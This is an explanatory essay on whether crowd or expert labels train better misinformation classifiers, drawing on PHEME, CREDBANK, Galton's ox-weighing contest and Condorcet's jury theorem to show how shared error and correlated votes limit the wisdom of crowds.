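# Crowd labels and expert labels for training misinformation classifiers

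## What misinformation classifiers learn from and who labels it

A misinformation classifier is a program that estimates whether a post, an online conversation or a news article is accurate. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which people label examples as accurate or inaccurate and a statistical procedure finds measurable traits associated with each label. Many classifiers detect what their labellers tended to call inaccurate, or something that happened to accompany it, without checking claims against outside evidence.

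It therefore matters who does the labelling. In *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, Buntain and Golbeck (2017) trained one classifier on the pooled judgements of paid non-experts and another on the judgements of journalists. They tested both on 35 Twitter threads about stories that other journalists had fact-checked. The crowd-trained classifier did better than chance, and the journalist-trained one did worse.

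One possible explanation is that many mediocre judges can together beat one good judge, if they are not too bad and do not all make the same mistakes. This finding runs through writing on group judgement from the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century to Francis Galton in the early twentieth. It is harder to tell whether those conditions held on Twitter, or whether they explain the result at all.

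### One thread, from tweet to score

On 3 November 2014, a rumour spread that the American singer Prince would give an unannounced concert in Toronto that evening, and it was convincing enough that people queued outside. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) includes one tweet about it as an example: "OMG. #Prince rumoured to be performing in Toronto today. Exciting!"

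To build a dataset called PHEME, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, captured tweets about the Toronto rumour from Twitter's live feed, kept those with at least a couple of retweets, and laid them out on a timeline. Journalists from the Swiss news service swissinfo.ch went through 241 of these tweets, marked 237 as rumours and sorted them into six stories. A script then gathered the replies, and the replies to those replies, so that each tweet became the root of a thread.

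Next, a rater, who may be a layperson or a professional, judges whether each item is accurate. The raters of the Toronto rumour were the journalists, who waited until the facts were established before marking the tweet above as false. Their verdict is an expert label, meaning a label given by one or more journalists, fact-checkers or other professionals.

A developer computes a crowd label from several non-experts' judgements of the same item. For *CREDBANK*, Mitra and Gilbert (2015) paid thirty online workers to rate each news event on a scale from −2 (certainly inaccurate) to +2 (certainly accurate). Suppose thirty such workers had rated the Toronto rumour on the evening itself, and eighteen had answered +2, six +1, four 0 and two −2. A majority vote would give the label "certainly accurate". The mean would be 38/30, or about 1.27, which is hard to interpret without knowing other events'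 scores. The same thirty answers can therefore produce different labels, depending on how the developer combines them.

Buntain and Golbeck also turned each thread into numbers by computing 45 features, including the number of tweets, the average age of the accounts, the use of exclamation marks, the share of replies that express disagreement, and how quickly the conversation grows. No feature records whether the thread's claim is true, for example whether Prince was in Toronto. The researchers then fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees (in this case a hundred) that each sort threads using a random selection of the features. Combining the trees' outputs gives each thread a score.

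Finally, the developers test the fitted classifier on threads that were not used to fit it. If those threads come from a different dataset, this is a transfer test. Either way, they need reference labels, which are the judgements they treat as correct when scoring. Journalists at BuzzFeed News supplied these labels in the 2017 study. Reference labels are still people's judgements, so if they come from the same experts who are being compared with a crowd, the crowd cannot do better than the experts.

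The score in that study is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three true threads score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false threads score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one true and one false thread. The true thread scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank false items above true ones.

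AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to all five leaves it at 0.83. The same holds when a crowd's average ratings are used directly as scores. Being too trusting by the same amount on every item doesn't change the crowd's AUC, but being too trusting about only some items can lower it.

### False, unverified and merely believable

On the evening in question the Toronto rumour was false, unverified and believable enough to queue for. These properties often come apart.

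Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define a rumour as a circulating item whose truth nobody has verified at the time of posting, and they object to papers that use the word only for false stories. Some rumours turn out to be true, such as the one that the Bern Museum of Fine Arts would accept a collection of modernist works kept by the son of a Nazi-era art dealer. In a PHEME sample of 330 threads, 159 were true, 68 were false and 103 stayed unverified. "Unverified" describes the evidence and doesn't mean half true. A developer who wants a classifier with two outputs has to leave those 103 threads out or force them into a class where they may not belong.

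Believability depends on how a claim strikes its readers. The same survey argues that crowd workers who are asked whether a claim is true will mostly report how credible it seems, because verifying it requires searching outside sources, which may be beyond the average worker. It cites an earlier experiment in which workers tended to mark inaccurate information as true. Buntain and Golbeck similarly suspect that, in their own data, journalists took "accuracy" to mean factual truth while the crowd took it to mean plausibility. If they are right, crowd and expert labels measure different things, and it would be a mistake to treat a crowd label as a noisy version of an expert label. Crowd labels could still help find false stories, as long as readers find false stories slightly less believable on average.

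Some claims cannot be judged from their text alone. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight expert annotators reviewed 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and all eight found that at least half could not be assessed without searching for further evidence. One example is a claim that "the senator" said the earth is flat, without naming the senator. Most of the datasets, including PHEME, did not meet a standard that three quarters of claims be checkable even with a web search. This standard is probably too harsh on PHEME's labels, since the journalists had followed the events as they happened and knew much that the text leaves out. The missing context still matters for a classifier whose only input is the text.

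### What crowds offer and what experts offer

Crowds can rate events within hours, as Mitra and Gilbert's workers did. Judging with hindsight, as the PHEME journalists did, takes longer because rumours need time to resolve. In the PHEME data, the median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve and the median false one over 14. Mitra and Gilbert also tried university reference librarians as expert raters, but concluded that a small pool of them could never keep pace with Twitter. Their crowd of 1,736 workers produced 31,470 credibility ratings.

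Coverage may matter more. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X (formerly Twitter), treats it as the key limit of professional fact-checking and a reason platforms turned to crowds, because most false content never gets a label. *Fact-check?* (2026) uses a collection of 118,112 claims that 39 professional organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. X users have written more than 3.1 million Community Notes, though several notes can concern one post.

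Professional fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they choose suspicious claims. Only 8% of the verdicts in that collection were on true claims. Volunteers have the same tendency, though it is weaker. In 19.6% of all Community Notes, the volunteer judged the post not misleading. A classifier needs accurate examples as well as inaccurate ones, and *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes how developers commonly fill the gap by adding articles from a few mainstream publishers. The classifier can then succeed by recognising a publisher's style, which is of little use for publishers not in its training data.

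Verhoeven and colleagues call manual verification by experts "prohibitively expensive" and observe that expert-labelled collections of articles tend to be much smaller than crowdsourced ones. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for a related task, labelling opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. The crowd cost £0.41 per example, with three workers annotating each, and finished each study within two days, while students took several weeks. A self-hosted language model would have cost at most about a quarter of a US cent per example. These prices are probably too low for misinformation, because checking a political claim takes longer than deciding whether a sentence praises a product.

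The first argument for expert labels is that experts research the claims they label. The PHEME journalists looked for official statements or other trustworthy evidence that settled each rumour. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) report that one of them, who was not a journalist, labelled the rumour stories from the five largest PHEME events as true, false or unverified, and matched the journalists on 60–65% of them. This result comes from one person, and agreeing with journalists is not quite the same as being right, but it suggests that the task is hard for someone without the journalists' knowledge of the events. Kochkina and colleagues contrast it with labelling whether a reply supports or denies a rumour, which non-experts can do from the text itself.

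The case also rests on professional standards, since all 39 organisations in the fact-checking collection are signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart. These shared standards do not produce a shared definition of misinformation, however. Verhoeven and colleagues point to substantial disagreement among specialists, especially over satire and propaganda, so two sets of expert labels can conflict even when nobody has made a factual mistake.

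### Competence and independence

Competence is a rater's probability of judging a given item correctly. It can vary by item, so someone who follows the Toronto music scene might be very good at judging items about Prince but very bad at judging items about a plane crash.

Raters' errors are independent if, once we know the truth about an item, learning that one rater got it wrong doesn't change how likely another is to have got it wrong. Among the thirty workers, one might click the wrong button and another might distrust anything with an exclamation mark. These individual errors are called rater noise, and averaging removes them. But if a well-known radio station had repeated the rumour and all thirty workers had seen its tweet, most would make the same mistake, and so would another thirty who read the same tweet. Raters can have this shared error without talking to one another, because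 seeing the same misleading evidence is enough.

Low agreement among raters is therefore tolerable if the disagreement is mostly noise. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment in which US-based crowd workers used a search engine to check politicians' statements. The workers agreed with one another rather little, and their backgrounds affected their ability to identify misinformation. The effect of background is the more worrying finding for anyone who wants to average labels, because people with similar backgrounds may misjudge the same statements in the same direction. If a crowd came mainly from one such group, making it larger would not remove the error.

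Crowds and experts do not always judge independently. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reviews research which found that Community Notes contributors often rely on professional fact-checks when they write. When they do, some of the crowd's agreement with the experts comes from the experts' own work.

### Better judges, better training labels, better value

People often conflate whether crowds judge better than experts, whether crowd labels train better classifiers, and whether crowd labels are worth more for the same money. Evidence on one of these questions can be weak evidence on the others. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of crowdsourced deepfake detection, cites research that small crowds can match fact-checkers and research that crowd labels can train automated systems. Both findings may well be true, but the first does not establish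 the second.

Researchers can test whether a crowd or an expert judges better without a classifier, by having both label the same items and comparing their answers with reference labels that neither produced. To compare the two sets of labels as training data, they need to train the same kind of classifier on each set and test both classifiers on the same new items.

The answers can differ because a classifier generalises over many items. Labelling errors unrelated to the features partly cancel across the training set, so many careless labels can train a better classifier than a few careful ones. This does not happen when errors follow a feature. If workers trust verified accounts too much, the classifier will learn the same bias, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce it. The choice of items also matters, since a classifier trained on flawless labels for breaking-news rumours could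 still perform poorly on partisan headlines. Buntain and Golbeck's result concerns only training, and their two groups of raters did not label the same threads.

A labelling budget can be spread over many items or concentrated on a few. At the sentiment-analysis rate of £0.41 for three judgements, £410 buys three judgements on each of 1,000 items, or thirty on each of 100. If an expert charged £10 an item (an invented figure), the same sum would buy 41 expert labels. The best choice depends on how competent the individual workers are, how far their errors overlap, and whether the classifier has a greater need for accurate labels or varied examples. Buntain and Golbeck describe crowd labels as the less expensive option but give no prices, so we can't calculate from their study how many journalist labels the crowd's wages would have bought.

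## Averaging: when the mean of many guesses beats one expert

Spending a labelling budget on several judgements of each item makes sense only if pooling them removes mistakes. The simplest way to pool numerical answers is to take their mean. The best-known demonstration that this can work well is a weight-guessing contest that the English statistician Francis Galton analysed in 1907.

### Galton's ox

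Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analyzed the roughly 800 cards, excluding 13 that were defective or illegible. The median of the remaining 787 guesses was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

Galton used the median because he treated each guess as a vote, and a majority of the voters would think any other figure too high or too low. When a reader of *Nature* said he would have liked to see the mean as well, Galton (1907) gave it as 1,197 lb in *Ballot Box*.

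Two of these figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, and someone trying to fix the mistake changed the last digit of the wrong number. With the correct figures, the median was 11 lb too high and the mean was exactly right.

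The mean's perfect accuracy was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb even if people had no tendency to guess high or low. One contest also can't settle whether the mean is better than the median. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) concludes that the median performs better overall, and Galton pointed out that removing a single value from a small group can change the mean a lot but the median very little. However, the mean is easier to analyse, and most of the theory is about it.

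Several things made the task easy for a crowd. People wrote their guesses on separate cards, and Galton thought them "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". The fee discouraged jokers, and the prize gave everyone a reason to try. The errors also fell on both sides of the truth. By Wallis's count, 352 guesses were too low, 434 were too high and one was exactly right. Presumably nobody had tried to make the ox look heavier or lighter than it was. But whoever wrote a false news story may have tried to make it look true, which pushes all its readers' guesses the same way.

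It is also unclear whether this was a crowd of non-experts. Galton wrote that the competitors included butchers, farmers, and others who relied on their own fancies. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader from Cornwall, objected that most people who entered such contests worked with cattle, so the result was a *vox expertorum*, a voice of experts. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were very wild, but he admitted he had "no facts" to test this. He suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation. The contest shows that the average of many people's guesses can be very accurate, but without knowing their occupations, we can learn little from it about how laypeople compare with butchers.

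### The crowd and its average member

Suppose four people guess 1,100, 1,190, 1,210 and 1,300 lb for an ox that weighs 1,190 lb. Their mean is 1,200 lb, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 8,100, 0, 400 and 12,100, which average 5,150. The squared distances of the guesses from their own mean are 10,000, 100, 100 and 10,000, which average 5,050. Subtracting 5,050 from 5,150 gives 100, the crowd's squared error.

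This works for any set of numbers. Let x be one person's guess, m the group's mean and y the truth. Each person's error is then

x − y = (m − y) + (x − m).

Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (m − y)² + (x − m)² + 2(m − y)(x − m).

Now average over everyone in the group. The last term disappears, because the guesses above the mean exactly balance those below it. Rearranging what remains gives

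(m − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − m)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives this result and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) calls it Page's diversity prediction theorem. In Galton's data, the average individual squared error was about 3,830, and essentially all of it came from the spread of the guesses.

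The identity guarantees that the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the members, but a particular person can still beat the mean. In the example, the second person did so by being exactly right, and an outside expert who missed by 5 lb would have done so too. The identity also holds for uninformed people who copy one another, so it can't explain why some crowds are accurate.

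More diverse guesses would make a crowd more accurate if the average individual error stayed the same, but spreading the guesses out usually increases that error too. Some writers have overlooked this and taken the minus sign to mean that diversity itself improves accuracy. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the spread more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, while the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

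A more useful measure of diversity is how often two people's guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. If one person guesses 1,150 lb and another 1,220 lb for an ox of 1,197 lb, they miss by 35 lb on average, but the mean of their guesses misses by only 12 lb. If they guess 1,207 and 1,227 lb, they miss by 20 lb on average, and the mean of their guesses also misses by 20 lb. (Averaging would still reduce squared error a little in the second case, because squaring gives more weight to the larger miss.) Two guesses drawn at random from Galton's crowd would have bracketed the ox's weight about 49% of the time, which is close to the maximum for a large crowd.

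Many people don't expect averaging to help. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, described five people whose forecasts of attendance at film screenings missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked 96 adults how far off the mean of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, which is right only if all five forecasters always err in the same direction.

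### How many laypeople equal one expert

To compare a crowd with an outside expert, we need to know which of its errors cancel. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias. For news it helps to add shared error as well:

error = constant tilt + shared error + rater noise.

The constant tilt is the same for every story. For example, a group of workers might rate every story 0.5 too high on a scale from −2 to +2. If a convincing doctored photograph leads the whole group to rate one story another 1.2 too high, that 1.2 is shared error.

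When we average n workers' ratings of a story, only the noise shrinks. If it is independent between workers and has variance S, the noise in their mean has variance S/n. Let T be the variance of the shared error across stories. With the tilt set aside, and assuming that the noise is unrelated to the shared error, the expected squared error of the mean is

T + S/n.

A larger crowd reduces the second term, S/n, but not the first, T. If an expert's expected squared error is E, the crowd does better once n is greater than S/(E − T), provided that T is below E. If T is at least E, no crowd is large enough to beat the expert.

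Suppose that E is 1 and S is 4, so that even a layperson with no shared error at all would be four times as inaccurate as the expert. The number of laypeople needed then depends on T:

| Shared error (T) | Expected squared error of one layperson | Laypeople needed to beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 4.65 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 4.95 | 81 |
| 1 or more | 5 or more | no number suffices |

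The laypeople in the first three rows perform about equally badly on their own. Testing them one at a time would barely reveal the difference between them, but that difference determines whether six people are enough or even eighty are too few.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the same limit using the correlation between two raters' errors, which is ρ = T/(T + S) in the notation used here. A group of n raters is then equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With T at 0.65, ρ is about 0.14, so twelve laypeople are equivalent to fewer than five independent raters, and adding more laypeople can never raise that figure above about seven.

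The gains from a larger crowd therefore become small fairly soon. If S is 4, going from one rater to twenty cuts the noise term from 4 to 0.2, and adding eighty more cuts it by only another 0.16. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports a similar pattern in an experiment where people estimated the answers to 40 questions. Even pairs were more accurate than individuals, but beyond 20 people, extra judges made very little difference.

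Experts benefit from averaging too, so a crowd that beats one expert may not beat several. Suppose half of the expert's expected squared error of 1 is noise and half is error that other experts share. The average of three such experts would have an expected squared error of 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 0.67. Twelve of the laypeople with T at 0.65 could beat one expert, but it would take 240 of them to match the three.

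The formula also depends on the raters working separately. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that letting people see one another's estimates makes the estimates more alike and can make the crowd less accurate. In the formula, a mistake that would have been one person's noise becomes shared error.

Raters can agree because they share knowledge or because they share errors, so T can't be estimated from their agreement alone. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses data in which crowd workers and experts rated the quality of text summaries. Each worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the mean of four other workers, so the workers were clearly responding to something in common. Yet the crowd's overall ratings correlated at only 0.068 with the experts'. The workers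 may have shared errors, or they may have been judging a different quality from the experts. Either way, a developer who wanted the experts' verdicts would gain very little by hiring more workers.

### Why a constant tilt leaves a ranking unchanged

The break-even calculation left out the tilt, which would add its square to the crowd's squared error at any crowd size. If the laypeople rated everything 1 too high, they could never match an expert whose squared error was 1. For many purposes, however, a developer only needs to know which stories are more accurate than others, and rating every story 1 too high doesn't change their order.

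A tilt is harmless for that purpose, just as adding 0.1 to every classifier score left the AUC unchanged. If a crowd without a tilt would give two stories mean ratings of 0.8 and −0.3, a tilt of 0.5 raises these to 1.3 and 0.2, and the first story still ranks higher. A shared error that raised only the second story's rating, from −0.3 to 0.9, would reverse the order.

A tilt does cause problems when a developer turns ratings into labels with a fixed cut-off. If everything above zero counts as accurate, the second story's label changes from inaccurate to accurate. The developer can instead set the cut-off relative to the other stories, such as by labelling the lowest-rated third inaccurate. This can fail if the tilt is large and the scale is short. On a scale that ends at +2, a very trusting crowd may give its top rating to stories it would otherwise have rated differently, so the tilt is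 no longer constant.

When people rank items directly, a constant bias can't arise. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment that Gordon published in 1924, in which 200 people ranked ten objects by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The participants must have made mostly different mistakes, which seems more likely when people compare weights than when they read the same persuasive story.

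### Choosing better raters

When some raters are better than others, averaging all of them may not be the best strategy. Mannes and colleagues compared it with following the person with the best record and with averaging a few people with good records. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, with nearly 1,400 participants and 31,700 estimates. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009.

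The table gives each strategy's error as a fraction of the average judge's, so lower is better. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person on the previous question or forecast | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd chosen on the previous question or forecast | 0.66 | 0.74 |
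| Small crowd chosen on the record so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |

In both collections, following the single judge with the best record was worse than averaging everyone. One reason is that a good record is partly luck. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005, but in the next half-year he came 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. A small crowd is safer because it only needs to include some of the better judges. Among the economists, the three with the best recent records were enough to beat the whole panel (0.75 against 0.79). In the laboratory data, small crowds on average did about as well as everyone together, and only groups of about seven chosen on their full record were clearly better.

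These comparisons are between members of the same panel. The economists were all professionals, so the finding that several of them beat the one who looks best does not show whether laypeople could beat any of them. To choose the best crowd workers, a developer would first have to score them on stories whose accuracy somebody had already established, probably with expert labels. Choosing the best workers would reduce shared error only if some workers had avoided the mistake that the others made.

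In *When is a crowd wise?*, Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has a lower expected squared error than one member picked at random, where the better members may have a higher chance of being picked. Their mathematical model allows members to be biased and their errors to be correlated. The full version of the paper, which has the same title, concludes that the simple average is very hard to beat. To do better with an individual, one would have to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time.

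This result may support crowd labels less strongly than it seems to, because a developer who hires a professional fact-checker is trying to do what the exception describes. The fact-checker also usually comes from outside the crowd, and may have spent hours researching a story that the workers judged in a minute. How much the result favours crowds therefore depends on whether professional credentials are a more reliable sign of skill than Sohn's good half-year was.

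### When everyone has the same wrong intuition

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, looked for a question that a crowd would collectively get wrong. Over a season of American football, fans wagered more than $20,000 on games against a point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect the stronger team to win. If the spread is 6.5 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if it wins by 7 or more. The researchers altered the spreads so that bets on favourites were more likely to lose, so a wise crowd should have backed the underdogs.

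The fans did the opposite and mostly picked favourites. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago press release, favourites made up 89% of the predictions, and still 83% when the researchers warned the bettors that the spreads had been increased. The bias grew as the season went on. In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains that people first ask the easier question of which team will win, and then rarely change their answer. Galton thought the prize made each competitor do his best, but these bettors kept making the same error despite money, experience and an explicit warning.

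Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed these data and found that the crowd's predictions were still better than the individuals' in every version of the experiment. This is compatible with the original finding because T + S/n is smaller than T + S however large T is, so a badly misled crowd can still be better than one of its misled members. A developer would be seriously mistaken to conclude from this that the crowd's labels were good.

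Changing the question worked better than warning people. When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to estimate the point difference between the teams, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The size of the shared error therefore depends on the question as well as the people, and a crowd that seems bad at judging news might do better if the question were worded differently.

Another way to reduce shared error is to mix people who make different mistakes. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that a crowd does best when its members' judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. Suppose the supporters of two rival parties each have a shared error with variance 1.5, and the two errors are unrelated. Neither group alone could beat an expert whose expected squared error is 1, however large the group was. But the mean of nine people from each group has an expected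 squared error of 1.5/2 + 4/18, or about 0.97, which is slightly better than the expert's. If each group were too trusting of exactly the stories that the other distrusted, their errors would cancel further and fewer people would be needed. Mixing the groups would not help with a doctored photograph that fooled both equally.

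## Majority voting: Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

Raters often give a verdict of accurate or inaccurate rather than a number, and developers usually combine these verdicts by majority vote. The main theory of when this works is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every voter has the same probability p > ½ of choosing the correct one, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the correct answer (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

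The majority of n voters is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of them are. The probability that exactly k are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding up the winning cases gives

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

For example, if three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

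### How many voters match an expert

| Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% |
| 17 | 80.1% |
| 37 | 89.2% |
| 39 | 89.8% |

It takes 17 of these voters to match one expert who is right 80% of the time. A majority of three such experts, if they are also independent, is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, and matching that takes 39 voters. In the averaging example, replacing one expert with three raised the number of laypeople needed from 12 to 240, because the laypeople shared some of their errors. Here the voters' errors are independent, so the number only slightly more than doubles, from 17 to 39. The number is more sensitive to the voters' competence. If each were right 55% of the time, it would take about 70 of them to match the single expert.

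The standard proof adds voters two at a time. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel out, and the remaining vote is right with probability p. The new voters then turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². When p is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new voters help more often than they hurt. The same is true whenever p is above ½ and below 1.

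In very large groups, the majority is almost certainly right even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since real electorates are not infallible. If p is below ½, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

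Some developers offer a third answer, such as "unverified". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), also by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes List and Goodin's extension of the theorem to this case. The most popular answer is almost certain to be right in a large enough group if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. For example, a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer would be enough if the chances of choosing the two wrong answers were 35% and 25%.

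### Stories that fool most raters

Condorcet's theorem uses a single probability, p, that a rater is right, but a rater's competence varies from story to story. Suppose that raters are right with probability 0.9 on two thirds of stories and 0.3 on the rest. The average rater is right 70% of the time, well above ½. But the majority vote of a very large crowd is right about every story in the first group and wrong about every story in the second, so it is right only 67% of the time.

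Smaller crowds do better than this. A majority vote of three raters is 72% accurate, because three raters gain more on the easy stories than they lose on the hard ones. Accuracy falls to 71.5% with five raters and 69.9% with nine, which is slightly worse than one person. A developer who saw the improvement from one rater to three might hire thirty, which would cost ten times as much as three and produce less accurate labels.

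Deliberately deceptive stories probably belong in the hard group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a trial in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Most jurors may be competent across all trials but incompetent in trials like that one. The number of such cases in a dataset depends on how its items were chosen. A sample of everything people post might contain few hoaxes that would fool a majority, but a sample of widely shared false stories could contain many, since being convincing probably helped them spread. A crowd's average accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well its majority will do on another.

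### Credulous raters

Raters may also be wrong mainly in one direction. Suppose they accept 95% of true stories and 70% of false ones. If half the stories are true, an individual is right 62.5% of the time. A large group deciding by majority vote accepts every story, so it is right 50% of the time and identifies none of the false ones.

The share of raters who accept a story still helps distinguish true stories from false ones. Out of thirty raters, about 28 or 29 accept a typical true story and about 21 accept a typical false one. If raters vote independently, using this share as the score gives an AUC of about 0.997, compared with 0.625 for one rater's verdicts. A developer who needs yes-or-no labels could require about 85% of raters to accept a story, instead of 50%, before labelling it true. The cut-off has to be this high because raters reject false stories six times as often as true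 ones but accept true stories only 1.36 times as often as false ones.

Adjusting the cut-off works only if the false stories are about equally convincing. If 97% of raters accept one particular hoax, it will rank above most true stories, so any cut-off that rejects it will reject most true stories too. Averaging cannot remove this shared error either.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a similar one-sided pattern in judgements of art. They asked art professionals and MIT graduate students to estimate the market prices of 90 twentieth-century works. Both groups leaned towards low prices. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each person may have already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, in which case counting the votes counted that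 shared knowledge once for every voter.

Ratings on a scale can preserve differences that are lost in a vote. If everyone rated true stories +2 and false ones +1, they would vote unanimously to accept both, but the mean ratings would separate them perfectly. This matters for CREDBANK, where workers' ratings clustered towards the top of the scale.

The median is less helpful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Morreau on when the median of many independent grades is reliable. A rater's chance of grading an item too high and chance of grading it too low must differ by less than the chance of grading it correctly. Nobody can grade a story too low if it deserves the lowest grade, so raters must give such a story that grade more than half the time. Credulous raters would fail this condition, even if their mean ratings ranked the stories well.

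### Votes that go wrong together

Condorcet's other condition, independence, is harder to defend. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions can still hold when votes are positively correlated, if the average correlation is low enough, though the limit gets stricter as the group grows (summarised in Kaniovski, 2008, *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*). Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, similarly finds that a well-chosen voting rule approaches the correct answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks as their number grows. This condition is plausible if each person talks to a few neighbours, but much less so if everyone has seen the same post.

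Even weak correlation between votes can make a majority much less accurate. In one of Kaniovski's models, the votes have no dependence beyond the correlation between pairs. If seventeen voters are each right 60% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.05, his formula puts the majority's accuracy at about 70%, compared with 80% if the votes were independent. Three such voters with a correlation of ⅓ are no more accurate than one. But in another of his models, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. The raters' competence and pairwise correlation are therefore not enough to calculate a majority's accuracy, because it also depends on how larger groups of raters err together.

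Negative correlation between voters can make a majority much more accurate. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If each of the other two is right 90% of the time, a voter picked at random is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time. A unanimous vote in this group is always wrong because it includes the voter who is certain to be wrong.

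Votes can be correlated even if the voters never communicate. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. They may still all be wrong because of a common cause, such as published accounts that make banks look healthier than they are, a faulty theory they all rely on, or weather that gives them all headaches.

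A single influential source can have an even more abrupt effect. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 60%. If voters copy the leader 10% of the time, then when the leader is wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the majority of a large crowd is almost certainly right. If they copy the leader 20% of the time, this probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the majority is almost certainly wrong whenever the leader is. The crowd is then right only about 60% of the time, no better than the leader alone. A large crowd loses its advantage once voters copy the leader more than one time in six. The "leader" for a news story could be a prominent account or the first reply under the post.

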